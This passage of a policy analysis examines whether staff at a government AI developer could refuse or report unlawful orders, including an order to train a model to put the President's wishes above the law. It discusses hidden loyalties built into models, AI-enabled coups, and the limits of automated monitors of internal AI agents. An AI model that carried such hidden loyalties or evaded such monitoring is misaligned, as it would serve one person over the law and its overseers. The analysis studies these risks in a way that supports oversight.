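Order B, the instruction to train the model to put the President's wishes above the law, would qualify only if an inspector general took a broad view. The engineer wouldn't have to name a broken law, because a serious "problem" or "deficiency" in an intelligence activity is enough. A model that helps its users break surveillance law would be a serious deficiency in an agency that relies on it to handle intercepted messages. The agency would call her complaint a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general,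 who works for the director and can be removed by the President, would decide whether it qualifies.

The engineer would have a stronger complaint if the agency misled Congress. Intelligence agencies have a legal duty to keep the two committees informed of their activities. If officials told a committee that the model always followed the law, and she had test results showing they knew otherwise, she could report a false statement to Congress. The exclusion for policy disagreements doesn't apply to that part of the definition. But she would need to know what the officials had said, and agencies usually brief the intelligence committees in closed sessions without the engineers.

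## Contractors and employees of AI companies

An engineer who works for a company has different rights from a civil servant working on the same model. Section 2302 of Title 5, which lets most civil servants refuse unlawful orders and report wrongdoing, doesn't cover her. If her employer punishes her for objecting, neither the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) nor the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) can hear her complaint. Congress has given contractors' employees a separate right to report wrongdoing. They can enforce it before a jury, which civil servants usually can't do. Congress has given much less protection to contractors' employees who refuse an order.

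### Why staff might stay on a company's payroll

The Energy Department owns its national laboratories but pays companies and universities to run nearly all of them. Its *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* regulations (eCFR, 2019) define a management and operating contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or leased research, production or testing establishment that is mainly devoted to the department's programmes. A frontier AI laboratory would fit that definition. The arrangement would be attractive because a contractor could pay engineers more than the civil service can.

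The government could also take control of a company and leave its workforce in place. In May 1946 President Truman seized most of the country's soft-coal mines during a strike. The companies' managers kept running them, and under the government's rules for the mines, the staff were not federal employees for the purposes of the employment statutes. In 1947 the Supreme Court nevertheless treated the government as the miners' employer when it decided that a judge could order them not to strike. A court could likewise treat the government as the employer of engineers at a seized AI company when it wanted to restrain them, even if they lacked a civil servant's protections.

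### Reporting under the contractor statutes

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code forbids federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from punishing employees for reporting wrongdoing. Section 4701 of Title 10 sets nearly identical rules for Defense Department and NASA contracts and grants. Employees can report much the same wrongdoing as civil servants and, like them, need only reasonably believe that it occurred. But a report of a violation of law is protected only if the violation is related to a federal contract or grant.

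The employee also has to choose the right person to tell. The statutes protect reports to:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor
- the federal officials who oversee the contract
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or colleague whose job includes investigating or correcting misconduct.

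Journalists are not on the list, so these statutes don't protect a contractor's employee who goes to a newspaper, even if she reveals nothing classified.

If the company retaliates, the employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to take her back, pay her damages and cover her legal costs. If the agency head denies relief, or has not decided within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue the company in federal district court, and either side can ask for a jury.

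In some ways this procedure is better than a civil servant's. Like an agency at the MSPB, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. But nobody in the executive branch can delay her case for years, and the court decides it afresh. Executive Order 14215, which requires federal employees to follow the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on the law, doesn't bind the judge or the jury. The company also can't make her waive these rights.

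She can sue only the company, though. If an agency official demanded her removal, the agency's head only has to consider disciplining him. And if the case involves classified work, the government can ask the judge to exclude evidence or dismiss the lawsuit to protect state secrets.

### When an official demands someone's removal

Both statutes forbid a company to retaliate at a federal official's request unless the request is a "non-discretionary directive" and within the official's authority. An agency that wanted to get rid of an engineer could therefore order the contractor to remove her, citing a contract clause that lets it decide who works on the project. She could argue that no official has the authority to order retaliation for a lawful report, but her case would fail if she lost that argument.

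The law for nuclear workers has no such exception. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer, worked for a subcontractor on a plant to treat radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington State. He was running a $500 million programme when he raised safety concerns in 2010. The main contractor, Bechtel, had him taken off the project, and he was left with nobody reporting to him. His employer argued that its contract allowed Bechtel to remove anyone it found "objectionable", according to *The Ninth Circuit Provides Clarity on ERA Whistleblower*, a note on the case by the law firm Pillsbury.

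The appeals court found "no meaningful distinction" between an employer that retaliates on its own behalf and one that does so to please a customer. It let Tamosaitis's claim against the subcontractor go to a jury but dismissed his claim against the Energy Department because he had named the department too late. The court kept both rulings in its amended opinion, summarised in Justia's *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2015). He settled that year for $4.1 million, five years after his removal.

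### Work the contractor statutes don't cover

Sections 4712 and 4701 don't apply to intelligence agencies. They also exclude any report by a contractor's employee that relates to an intelligence agency's activities or that she could make only because of her work for one. Several national laboratories do work for the Energy Department's intelligence office. The two sections could protect an engineer there if she reports on a model she built for climate research, but not if she reports on the same model adapted for spying. However, 50 U.S.C. 3234, the reprisal law for intelligence staff, also covers contractors' employees.

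Protection may also depend on the type of agreement. The Pentagon often buys AI prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which free companies from most procurement rules, and it used one for its $200 million award to OpenAI in 2025. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, and an other transaction is by definition neither. An engineer on such a project might therefore be protected under section 4701 only if she reported a danger to public health or safety, which doesn't have to involve a contract, and her company counted as a contractor because of some other agreement.

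### Refusing as a contractor's employee

Neither section 4712 nor section 4701 protects an employee who refuses an order. Energy Department contractors are a partial exception because two other sets of rules apply to them.

The first, Part 708 of the department's regulations, protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity because she believes it would violate a federal health or safety law, or because she reasonably fears it would seriously injure her, her colleagues or the public. Before refusing, she must ask the employer to correct the problem, and within 30 days of refusing she must report it to the employer or a responsible official. If the employer retaliates, she has 90 days to file a complaint.

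Part 708 gives employees more room to refuse dangerous orders than civil service law does. A civil servant probably has no right to refuse an order to remove a model's pathogen safeguards. An engineer at an Energy Department laboratory could refuse such an order and argue that a reasonable person would see a substantial risk of serious injury. Her employer would reply that the risk depended on what a later user did.

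Part 708 wouldn't help her refuse Order A, the instruction to search government records for the President's political opponents, because the Privacy Act isn't a health or safety law. The department's contracting rules (*Scope of subpart*) describe Part 708 more broadly, as covering refusal "to engage in illegal or dangerous activities". She could cite that description, but Part 708's narrower wording would probably prevail.

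An Energy Department office decides complaints under Part 708, and the Secretary can overrule it in extraordinary circumstances. The office can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. The department has been reluctant to penalise its contractors in other ways. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years.

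The second set of rules, 42 U.S.C. 5851, protects nuclear industry workers who refuse to do something that the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act makes unlawful, if they have told their employer what is illegal about it. It covers the Energy Department and the contractors it indemnifies against nuclear accidents, except those in the naval reactor programme. Workers have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if it hasn't made a final decision within a year.

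This could matter for an AI model trained on nuclear weapons data. The Atomic Energy Act restricts who may receive such data, so an engineer could refuse to give access to people without clearances. The Act is also irrelevant to Order A.

### Private employees and state law

No general federal statute protects private employees who report wrongdoing, so they rely much more on state law. Courts in most states let an employee sue if her employer fired her for refusing to commit a crime, and the two states where AI companies employ the most people give employees broader protection.

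California's Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in activity that would violate a statute or regulation. A state appeals court ruled in 2019 that the activity must actually be unlawful, so the law does not protect an employee who mistakenly believes it is illegal. The same is probably true in the civil service. New York protects refusal if the employee reasonably believes the activity is illegal. An engineer in New York therefore has a stronger right to refuse Order A than a civil servant in Washington, at least on paper.

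State law may not apply in the places where a government developer would build its models. If a state has given up jurisdiction over a piece of federal land, the laws it passes later generally don't apply there. For that reason, a California court in 2000 rejected the whistleblower claims of a Lockheed Martin employee who worked at Vandenberg Air Force Base.

### California's AI law

California also has a whistleblower law specifically for frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees who report that a developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or compliance staff inside the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's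 *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

Large developers must offer an anonymous channel for reports. They must tell an employee who reports what they are doing about her report each month, and give their officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover her lawyers' fees.

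SB 53 would be of little use against either example order. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) reports that a catastrophic risk under the law must threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. A list of the President's opponents would not pose such a threat by itself. Order B, the instruction to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law, would qualify only if an employee could connect the training to a disaster of that size. The definition also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and a company would rely on that exclusion if the Justice Department had approved the work. The retaliation rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who links databases has to rely on the ordinary Labor Code.

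### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give federal protection to AI employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to their company, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An employee who suffered retaliation could go to the Labor Department or to federal court. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

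The bill was still in committee in July 2026 and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think it does most of what a strong law should, but warn that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte published a discussion draft of a wider AI bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

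Neither proposal would necessarily help the staff of a federal agency. Courts let people sue the government only where Congress has clearly allowed it, so a bill that simply barred "employers" from retaliating might not apply to an agency.

### If the employer became federal

If a government only bought shares in an AI company, the company's employees would keep their rights under state law. If the company also had a federal contract, section 4712 or 4701 would protect them as well.

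Compelling a company to do the work could weaken those rights even if its employees kept the same employer. The Defense Production Act lets the President make companies put government orders first, and it protects them from liability for damages that result from complying. A company that fired an engineer for holding up such an order might try to use that defence if she sued.

The staff would lose most of these protections if Congress made them federal employees. States can't regulate how a federal agency treats its employees, so SB 53 and the rest of California's and New York's employment law would no longer apply. Sections 4712 and 4701 and Part 708 would also stop applying, because the staff would no longer work for a contractor. Only section 5851 would still apply, and only at the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The staff would gain the protections of section 2302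 if their jobs were covered positions. If Congress put the company inside the National Security Agency, the staff would lose their state-law right to refuse unlawful orders and get no equivalent.

### Order A from three positions

The table compares three engineers who receive all of Order A. None of their work is classified or for an intelligence agency. The contractor's employee could also use state law if it applies where she works. The company's employee could use the contractor statutes if her company has a federal contract.

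| | Company employee in California | Contractor's employee | Civil servant in a covered position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the order | Protected by state law if the search is illegal | Not protected by the contractor statutes | Protected if obeying would break a law, rule or regulation |
| Reporting it to an inspector general | Protected | Protected if the search relates to the contract | Protected |
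| Telling a journalist | Generally not protected | Not protected | Protected unless a statute forbids disclosure |
| Who decides a retaliation claim | State court, with a jury | Agency head, then federal court with a jury | OSC, then the MSPB |
| Main weakness | Federal orders and federal land can displace state law | An official can order her removal | Long delays, and the President can remove the enforcers |

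All three would have to refuse, because the search is a crime no matter who employs them. The Privacy Act's criminal penalties apply to contractors' staff who run a system of records for an agency. The contractor's employee is in the worst position because she can be prosecuted for obeying, and no federal whistleblower statute prohibits her employer from firing her for refusing. She should report the order to an inspector general or a member of Congress before she refuses it, so that she has already made a protected disclosure by the time anyone decides to punish her.

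## Whether engineers could stop misuse

An engineer at a government AI developer can be within her rights when she refuses an order, win her job back years later, and still have failed to stop the work. The argument that staff could stop it depends on six claims:

1. The misuse needs their hands.
2. They can see what the work is for.
3. They recognise it as unlawful.
4. Enough of them refuse at once.
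5. The agency can't quickly replace them.
6. A report reaches someone with power in time to prevent the harm.

Staff can block an order by refusing it only if the first five claims are all true. A single employee who understands the order can report it, but she then depends on whoever receives the report to act.

### How many people the work needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that illegal seizures of power have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do those people's work and obeyed only him would no longer need their cooperation. The report also warns that someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, or that a few people could gain sole access to the most capable systems.

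The same reasoning applies to abuses well short of a coup. Suppose an order needs twelve people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If AI agents do most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. People don't decide independently, since a refusal may embolden others and a firing may frighten them. But when fewer people are involved, an objection is less likely.

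AI agents already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated the work on a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least AL3, where the model can do large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

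Anthropic compiled these figures from its own internal records, and its September post notes that its own models made the ratings. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from companies. The figures also measure shares of the work, not of the staff. If Claude leads a quarter of the research, somebody still supervises that quarter and could refuse to do so.

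AI models are getting better at engineers' work, though the exact numbers are less clear than the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Rerunning other people's code is routine work that used to need many junior staff.

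For now, both example orders would still need people to carry them out. Order A, to search government records for the President's political opponents, needs someone to approve access to databases that belong to several agencies. Order B, to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law, needs someone to decide which behaviour to reward. But the number of people involved could shrink within a few years, and a developer with good models would probably use them for its own engineering first.

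If models do more of the work, it matters more whether they refuse. The Defense Department has treated refusal as a danger. After Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, the department barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the two bans on 25 September 2026. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the government showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government also argued that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found that concern reasonable.

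Anthropic had won in a California court in August, under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company had already resolved the refusals the Washington court cited. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposes the request. If the ruling stands, an agency could present something close to Order B as a matter of reliability, by saying it only wants a model that won't refuse in an emergency.

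### What engineers can see

An engineer can't object to a purpose she doesn't know about, and the rules on classified work often deliberately keep staff from knowing it. A security clearance only makes her eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. She also needs a job-related reason to see them, which officials call "need-to-know". Agencies divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, and before she can enter one, an official has to approve her, brief her on its rules and have her sign a nondisclosure agreement.

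Special access programmes restrict other sensitive work, such as new weapons, in a similar way. The executive order on classification directs agencies to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For a few Pentagon programmes, the Secretary of Defense can leave details out of the usual reports to Congress and inform only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees.

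Someone who works in one compartment is not allowed to ask a colleague what happens in another. This rule usefully limits what a single spy or leaker can give away, but it can also keep staff from knowing the purpose of their own work. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of them learned what the machines were for only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

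Technical staff sometimes work out more than their managers tell them. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, looked after equipment in San Francisco that fed a locked room. He concluded from the wiring documents that the company was copying internet traffic for the National Security Agency, and in 2006 he gave them to a civil liberties group that was suing AT&T. An engineer who links two databases might make a similar guess from the fields she has to match. But Klein had the wiring documents as evidence, and he had left the company before he went public.

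In April 2026, while Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive to refuse. They said the models might be used for harmful purposes "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Google signed the deal anyway. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seems to have no right to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI and "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deploys it, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

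Engineers at a government developer would work inside the classified network that Google's staff can't enter, which would give them one advantage in stopping misuse. They still might not see how the model is used, because the people who train it and the people who query it could be in different compartments.

Automation also reduces what any one person sees. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and humans received about 50 of them. Anthropic designed these checks to catch agents that misbehave, and they wouldn't necessarily catch agents that competently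 did something illegal for the person in charge. The records could be excellent evidence for an inspector general, but someone would have to know there was a reason to check them.

### Recognising an unlawful order

Knowing the purpose of an order doesn't always settle whether it is unlawful. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites lawyers who say US agencies can currently buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. An engineer might fully understand such a project and object to it, but have little law to cite. If the project targeted the President's critics, she could still cite the First Amendment, but not most of the privacy statutes that make Order A an easy case.

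A court took 21 months to rule on a more ordinary question, whether a federal agency had broken privacy law by sharing its records. On 20 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) started giving members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to its systems. By 6 March, 20 of them had access to at least 14 systems, most of which held personal information, and nearly all had administrator rights. Unions and employees sued in February 2025. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that OPM had violated the Privacy Act because it had never shown that DOGE's members needed the records for their work.

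The request would have looked lawful to an OPM technician who had to open one of those accounts in January 2025. The President had just signed an executive order telling DOGE to modernise federal technology, and that work often requires access to systems. The access was illegal because there was no specific need for it, and Cote could find that only after the government failed to produce evidence of one. The technician could have noticed that some of the new administrators hadn't finished their mandatory privacy training, which was a good reason to ask questions, though perhaps not to refuse.

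Order B has almost the opposite problem. The engineers themselves write the examples in which the model obeys an illegal request, so they can't mistake the purpose, but they have little law to cite against the order.

### Refusing together

OpenAI's employees are the best example of a workforce that got what it demanded. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

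Few groups of staff could repeat this. Nearly everyone signed, they all had other jobs to go to, and the company would have been worth little without them. Many also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. They used their power against a board whose job was to supervise the chief executive, which shows that staff who can block a bad order can also defeat people trying to prevent one.

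In 2018, Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), so the Pentagon could continue it.

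In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits on military use. More than 200 signed on the first day, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported, and nearly 900 had signed by 10 March. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*.

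Over 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and Google signed in the spring. The protests had some effect at OpenAI, where Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google did not change its position, although about a thousand people eventually signed the letter against its contract.

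A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened tech workers since 2018. The former employee also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven dispute, which makes it harder to organise. Google's managers could also argue that their competitors had accepted the same terms.

Those who left went one at a time. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned by early March, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, in June. Kirsch and an engineer, Sofia Liguori, left DeepMind in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori objected to contracts already in force and was not acting on speculative fears about AI. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and that "you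 feel you are being watched". Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Each departure was in the news for about a day, but neither company lost several key people in the same week.

**The ban on strikes.** Federal employees can't safely copy the OpenAI staff's threat. 5 U.S.C. 7311 bars anyone who takes part in a strike against the US government from holding a federal job, and 18 U.S.C. 1918 makes a violation punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. The government hasn't always enforced the ban. In March 1970 about 200,000 postal workers went on strike over pay. President Nixon sent troops to handle New York's mail, but the strikers kept their jobs and won a raise. But in August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and the government refused to rehire them as controllers until 1993.

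It isn't clear that several civil servants who refused the same unlawful order would be on strike. They could argue that a strike means withholding work they owe the government, and that nobody owes it illegal work. No court appears to have ruled on a case of this kind. If the order later turned out to be lawful, people who had agreed to refuse together could face prosecution as well as dismissal. Each would be safer refusing individually and naming the law she relied on, but that makes it harder to know how many others will refuse. They can still petition Congress together.

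Service members face much greater danger, because refusing orders jointly with the intent of overriding lawful military authority is mutiny, which carries a maximum penalty of death. Contractors' employees have more freedom. In 2015 about 1,100 workers struck over pay and benefits at Pantex, the Texas plant where a contractor assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons for the government. But labour law protects such a strike much more clearly than one over what a product is for.

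A new government AI developer would choose nearly all its staff, so its hiring could determine how many of them would ever refuse unlawful orders. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to ask applicants for career jobs to write an essay on how they would help advance the President's policies and executive orders. More than 70,000 job postings included the question, for positions as varied as crane operator and nuclear materials courier, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. In September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked the question while a lawsuit by three unions continues. He found that the question probably violates free speech, and that the unions' members reasonably saw it as an attempt to discover applicants' politics.

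OPM had defended the question as optional and said that agencies could not base hiring decisions on political beliefs. There is no published evidence of how many people the question kept out. Even if no manager read the answers, it could have discouraged some people from applying.

### Replacing the people who refuse

If one person in ten would refuse an order, a manager who needs twelve willing people can find them by asking roughly thirteen. If nine in ten would refuse, she has to ask roughly 120, and even a large AI developer may not have 120 people who can do a particular job. So a few refusals matter only if the work needs rare skills or the people who refuse are the only ones with access.

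The Justice Department took only days to replace a prosecutor who refused to drop the corruption case against Eric Adams, then the mayor of New York. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the official whom Erez Reuveni later accused over the deportation flights, told prosecutors in Manhattan to drop the case, arguing that it was keeping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, refused and resigned on 13 February. She wrote to the Attorney General that Adams's lawyers had proposed what amounted to a trade of his help for an end to the case, which the lawyers denied.

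Bove transferred the case to the department's public integrity lawyers in Washington, and several of them also resigned. Hagan Scotten, who had led the prosecution, wrote in his resignation letter that the department would eventually find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion. On 14 February Bove told the remaining public integrity lawyers that he needed a signature. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed to sign, reportedly to protect his colleagues, and the department filed the motion that evening. At least seven prosecutors had resigned by then. Although they were senior, acted almost together and had an unusually clear ethical objection, they delayed the motion by only four days.

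An agency can also make its staff unnecessary by giving their access to other people. MeriTalk reports that OPM's career database administrators temporarily lost access to their systems while DOGE's members received broader permissions. Cote didn't find that the administrators had refused to do anything. But administrators without access can't prevent misuse by refusing to take part, and they can't see what the new users are doing.

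Engineers who build frontier models are harder to replace than lawyers who can sign a motion. Few people have trained such a model, and much of what they know isn't written down. But the government might still manage without them. Air traffic controllers also need years of training, yet after Reagan fired the controllers who went on strike, supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined kept much of the schedule running. There were fewer flights and the system took years to recover, but the government was willing to accept that.

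Neither example order would need the rarest skills. A competent database engineer could do most of the work in Order A. Order B calls for further training of an existing model, which takes fewer specialists than building one. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that protest gets harder as automation reduces staff. The same would be true at a government developer whose AI agents could take over a refuser's tasks.

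### Reporting in time

Reporting misuse can work when refusals fail, because the right official can stop everyone at once. But the official channels are slow. An urgent concern from an intelligence agency takes up to three weeks to reach Congress when everything goes well, and the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months.

Courts were not much faster to act over OPM's records. The plaintiffs sued within weeks of the first access, but Cote did not issue a preliminary injunction until June 2025, more than four months after DOGE's members started using the systems. Her final ruling left the remedy for later. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that the plaintiffs want her to order the deletion of any data that DOGE extracted. OPM says an internal investigation in 2026 found no sign that anyone had copied the plaintiffs'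 information out of its systems, and it has withdrawn the permissions. That may be true, but OPM, which gave the access, also ran the investigation, a year after the event. Cote wrote that the effectiveness of legal safeguards "ultimately depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them".

The Adams case went faster partly because prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop charges. By the time the motion reached Judge Dale Ho, the resignation letters were public. He asked an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to argue the questions that neither side would raise. The department had asked to be able to bring the case back, but on 2 April Ho dismissed it permanently, reasoning that the mayor would otherwise seem to depend on the administration's goodwill for his freedom. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote. No judge has to approve a training run or a database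 query, so an engineer's report would have to get someone's attention without a judge's review.

An engineer might also reach the right person and fail to persuade them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside Google. He had better access to the people in charge than most engineers do. He took his case to Dean over lunch, then tried the chief executive, and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. Managers had insisted that Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, and Turner left after it did.

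The time available to prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. The search in Order A might take hours, but a list of names hurts people only when officials act on it by opening audits or investigations that last for months. A report that arrives after the search can still prevent most of the harm. With Order B, the harm may not begin until the agency deploys the model, which could leave months to intervene. But a retrained model might behave normally in nearly every conversation, so the person who receives the report has to be able to test the model or trust the engineer who did.

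### What refusal can achieve anyway

The Adams prosecutors failed to save the case, but they changed how it ended. The public and the judge learned from their letters why the department wanted the dismissal, and the administration lost the power to revive the charges. If Sassoon had quietly signed the motion, Ho would have had much less reason to examine it closely. Even a delay of a few days can matter when an election, a court hearing or a vote on an agency's budget is close. An engineer who refuses in writing also creates a record that investigators can use later.

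Expecting resistance can also make a president withdraw an order or never give it. In July 1970 Nixon approved a plan by Tom Huston, a White House aide, to spy on domestic radicals by burglary and by opening mail. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, objected, probably more to protect the bureau than the radicals, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. In 2004, facing senior officials who were ready to resign, President Bush changed the National Security Agency's surveillance programme. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the orders that presidents never gave because they expected a refusal or a leak. It may well be the most important effect, since it works even if every refuser would be easy to replace.

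But a president who expects refusal can look for people who won't refuse. A year after Hoover's objection in 1970, the White House set up its own team, whose members broke into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits by excluding the company and signing with others. The prospect of refusal therefore deters misuse best when the president has no one to use instead of the staff who might object, as was the case for about a year after Hoover objected.

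Order B would provide such an alternative, because its model would do work that analysts or database engineers might refuse. The president would still need people to make arrests, prosecute and judge, and they could refuse too. The engineers who train the model would be among the last technical staff whose objections he had to consider.

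## What a statute could add

Congress could make it safer to refuse unlawful orders and report misuse, and could get reports to someone outside the executive branch faster. It can't make a developer need more engineers or tell the engineers what their work is for. Watchdog groups, former officials and members of Congress have proposed some of the necessary changes, mostly with ordinary civil servants in mind. No pending bill appears to cover the remaining changes.

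Any of these changes would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, called this a ratchet, because Congress can delegate power by a simple majority but may need "a veto-proof supermajority" to get it back. A president who doesn't plan to break the law might still sign such a bill. Trump signed the 2017 act that let employees refuse to violate regulations as well as statutes.

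### Naming the developer in section 2302

The President can remove a job from section 2302 by deciding that it involves making policy or by excluding it for reasons of good administration. Congress could close both exclusions by naming the developer in the statute.

Congress did something similar for airport screeners in 2012. The provision names the Transportation Security Administration and applies the rules on whistleblowing and on refusing unlawful orders to all its staff "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It also gives them the remedies that other civil servants have.

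A clause that covered only the agency developing the model would be easy to avoid, because a president could move the model to the National Security Agency (NSA), which section 2302 excludes. Congress would do better to protect anyone who trains, tests or operates a frontier model for the government, whichever agency employs them.

This would place only a small burden on managers, since they could still remove a head of safety who ignored lawful instructions. But they would have to defend more firings before an outside body, and some of the complaints would be unfounded.

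The change would help with Order A, the instruction to search government records for the President's political opponents, by protecting the managers who would see the whole order first. It wouldn't protect anyone who refused Order B, the instruction to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law, because that order breaks no clear law. But it would stop a president from reclassifying an engineer's job after she reported the training to Congress.

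### The Saving the Civil Service Act

The closest bill in Congress targets Schedule F in general. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the House version, Congress' *H.R. 492* (2025), on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump reinstated the schedule. The bill would let agencies take jobs out of the competitive service only under Schedules A to E as they stood on 30 September 2020, according to PolicySoup's *S. 134 (119th) Bill Overview*. Trump created Schedule F three weeks after that date.

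The bill would also limit how many people an agency could move out of the competitive service in one presidential term. According to LegisTrack, a bill-tracking site, the limit would be 1% of the agency's staff or five people, whichever is greater. Under the Senate version, *S. 134* (2025), each employee would have to consent in writing to being moved, and the government's personnel director would have to send Congress a yearly list of the jobs agencies had moved.

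At a developer with 400 staff the limit would be five people, which is enough to cover its director and its heads of safety, security and testing. The consent rule would therefore matter more than the limit, but employers can easily pressure people into consenting. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) describes the form that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) drafted for people moved into Schedule Policy/Career. They have to declare that they "knowingly and voluntarily accept this reassignment", and they lose the job if they don't agree. A consent rule would need to forbid making people choose between consenting and losing their job.

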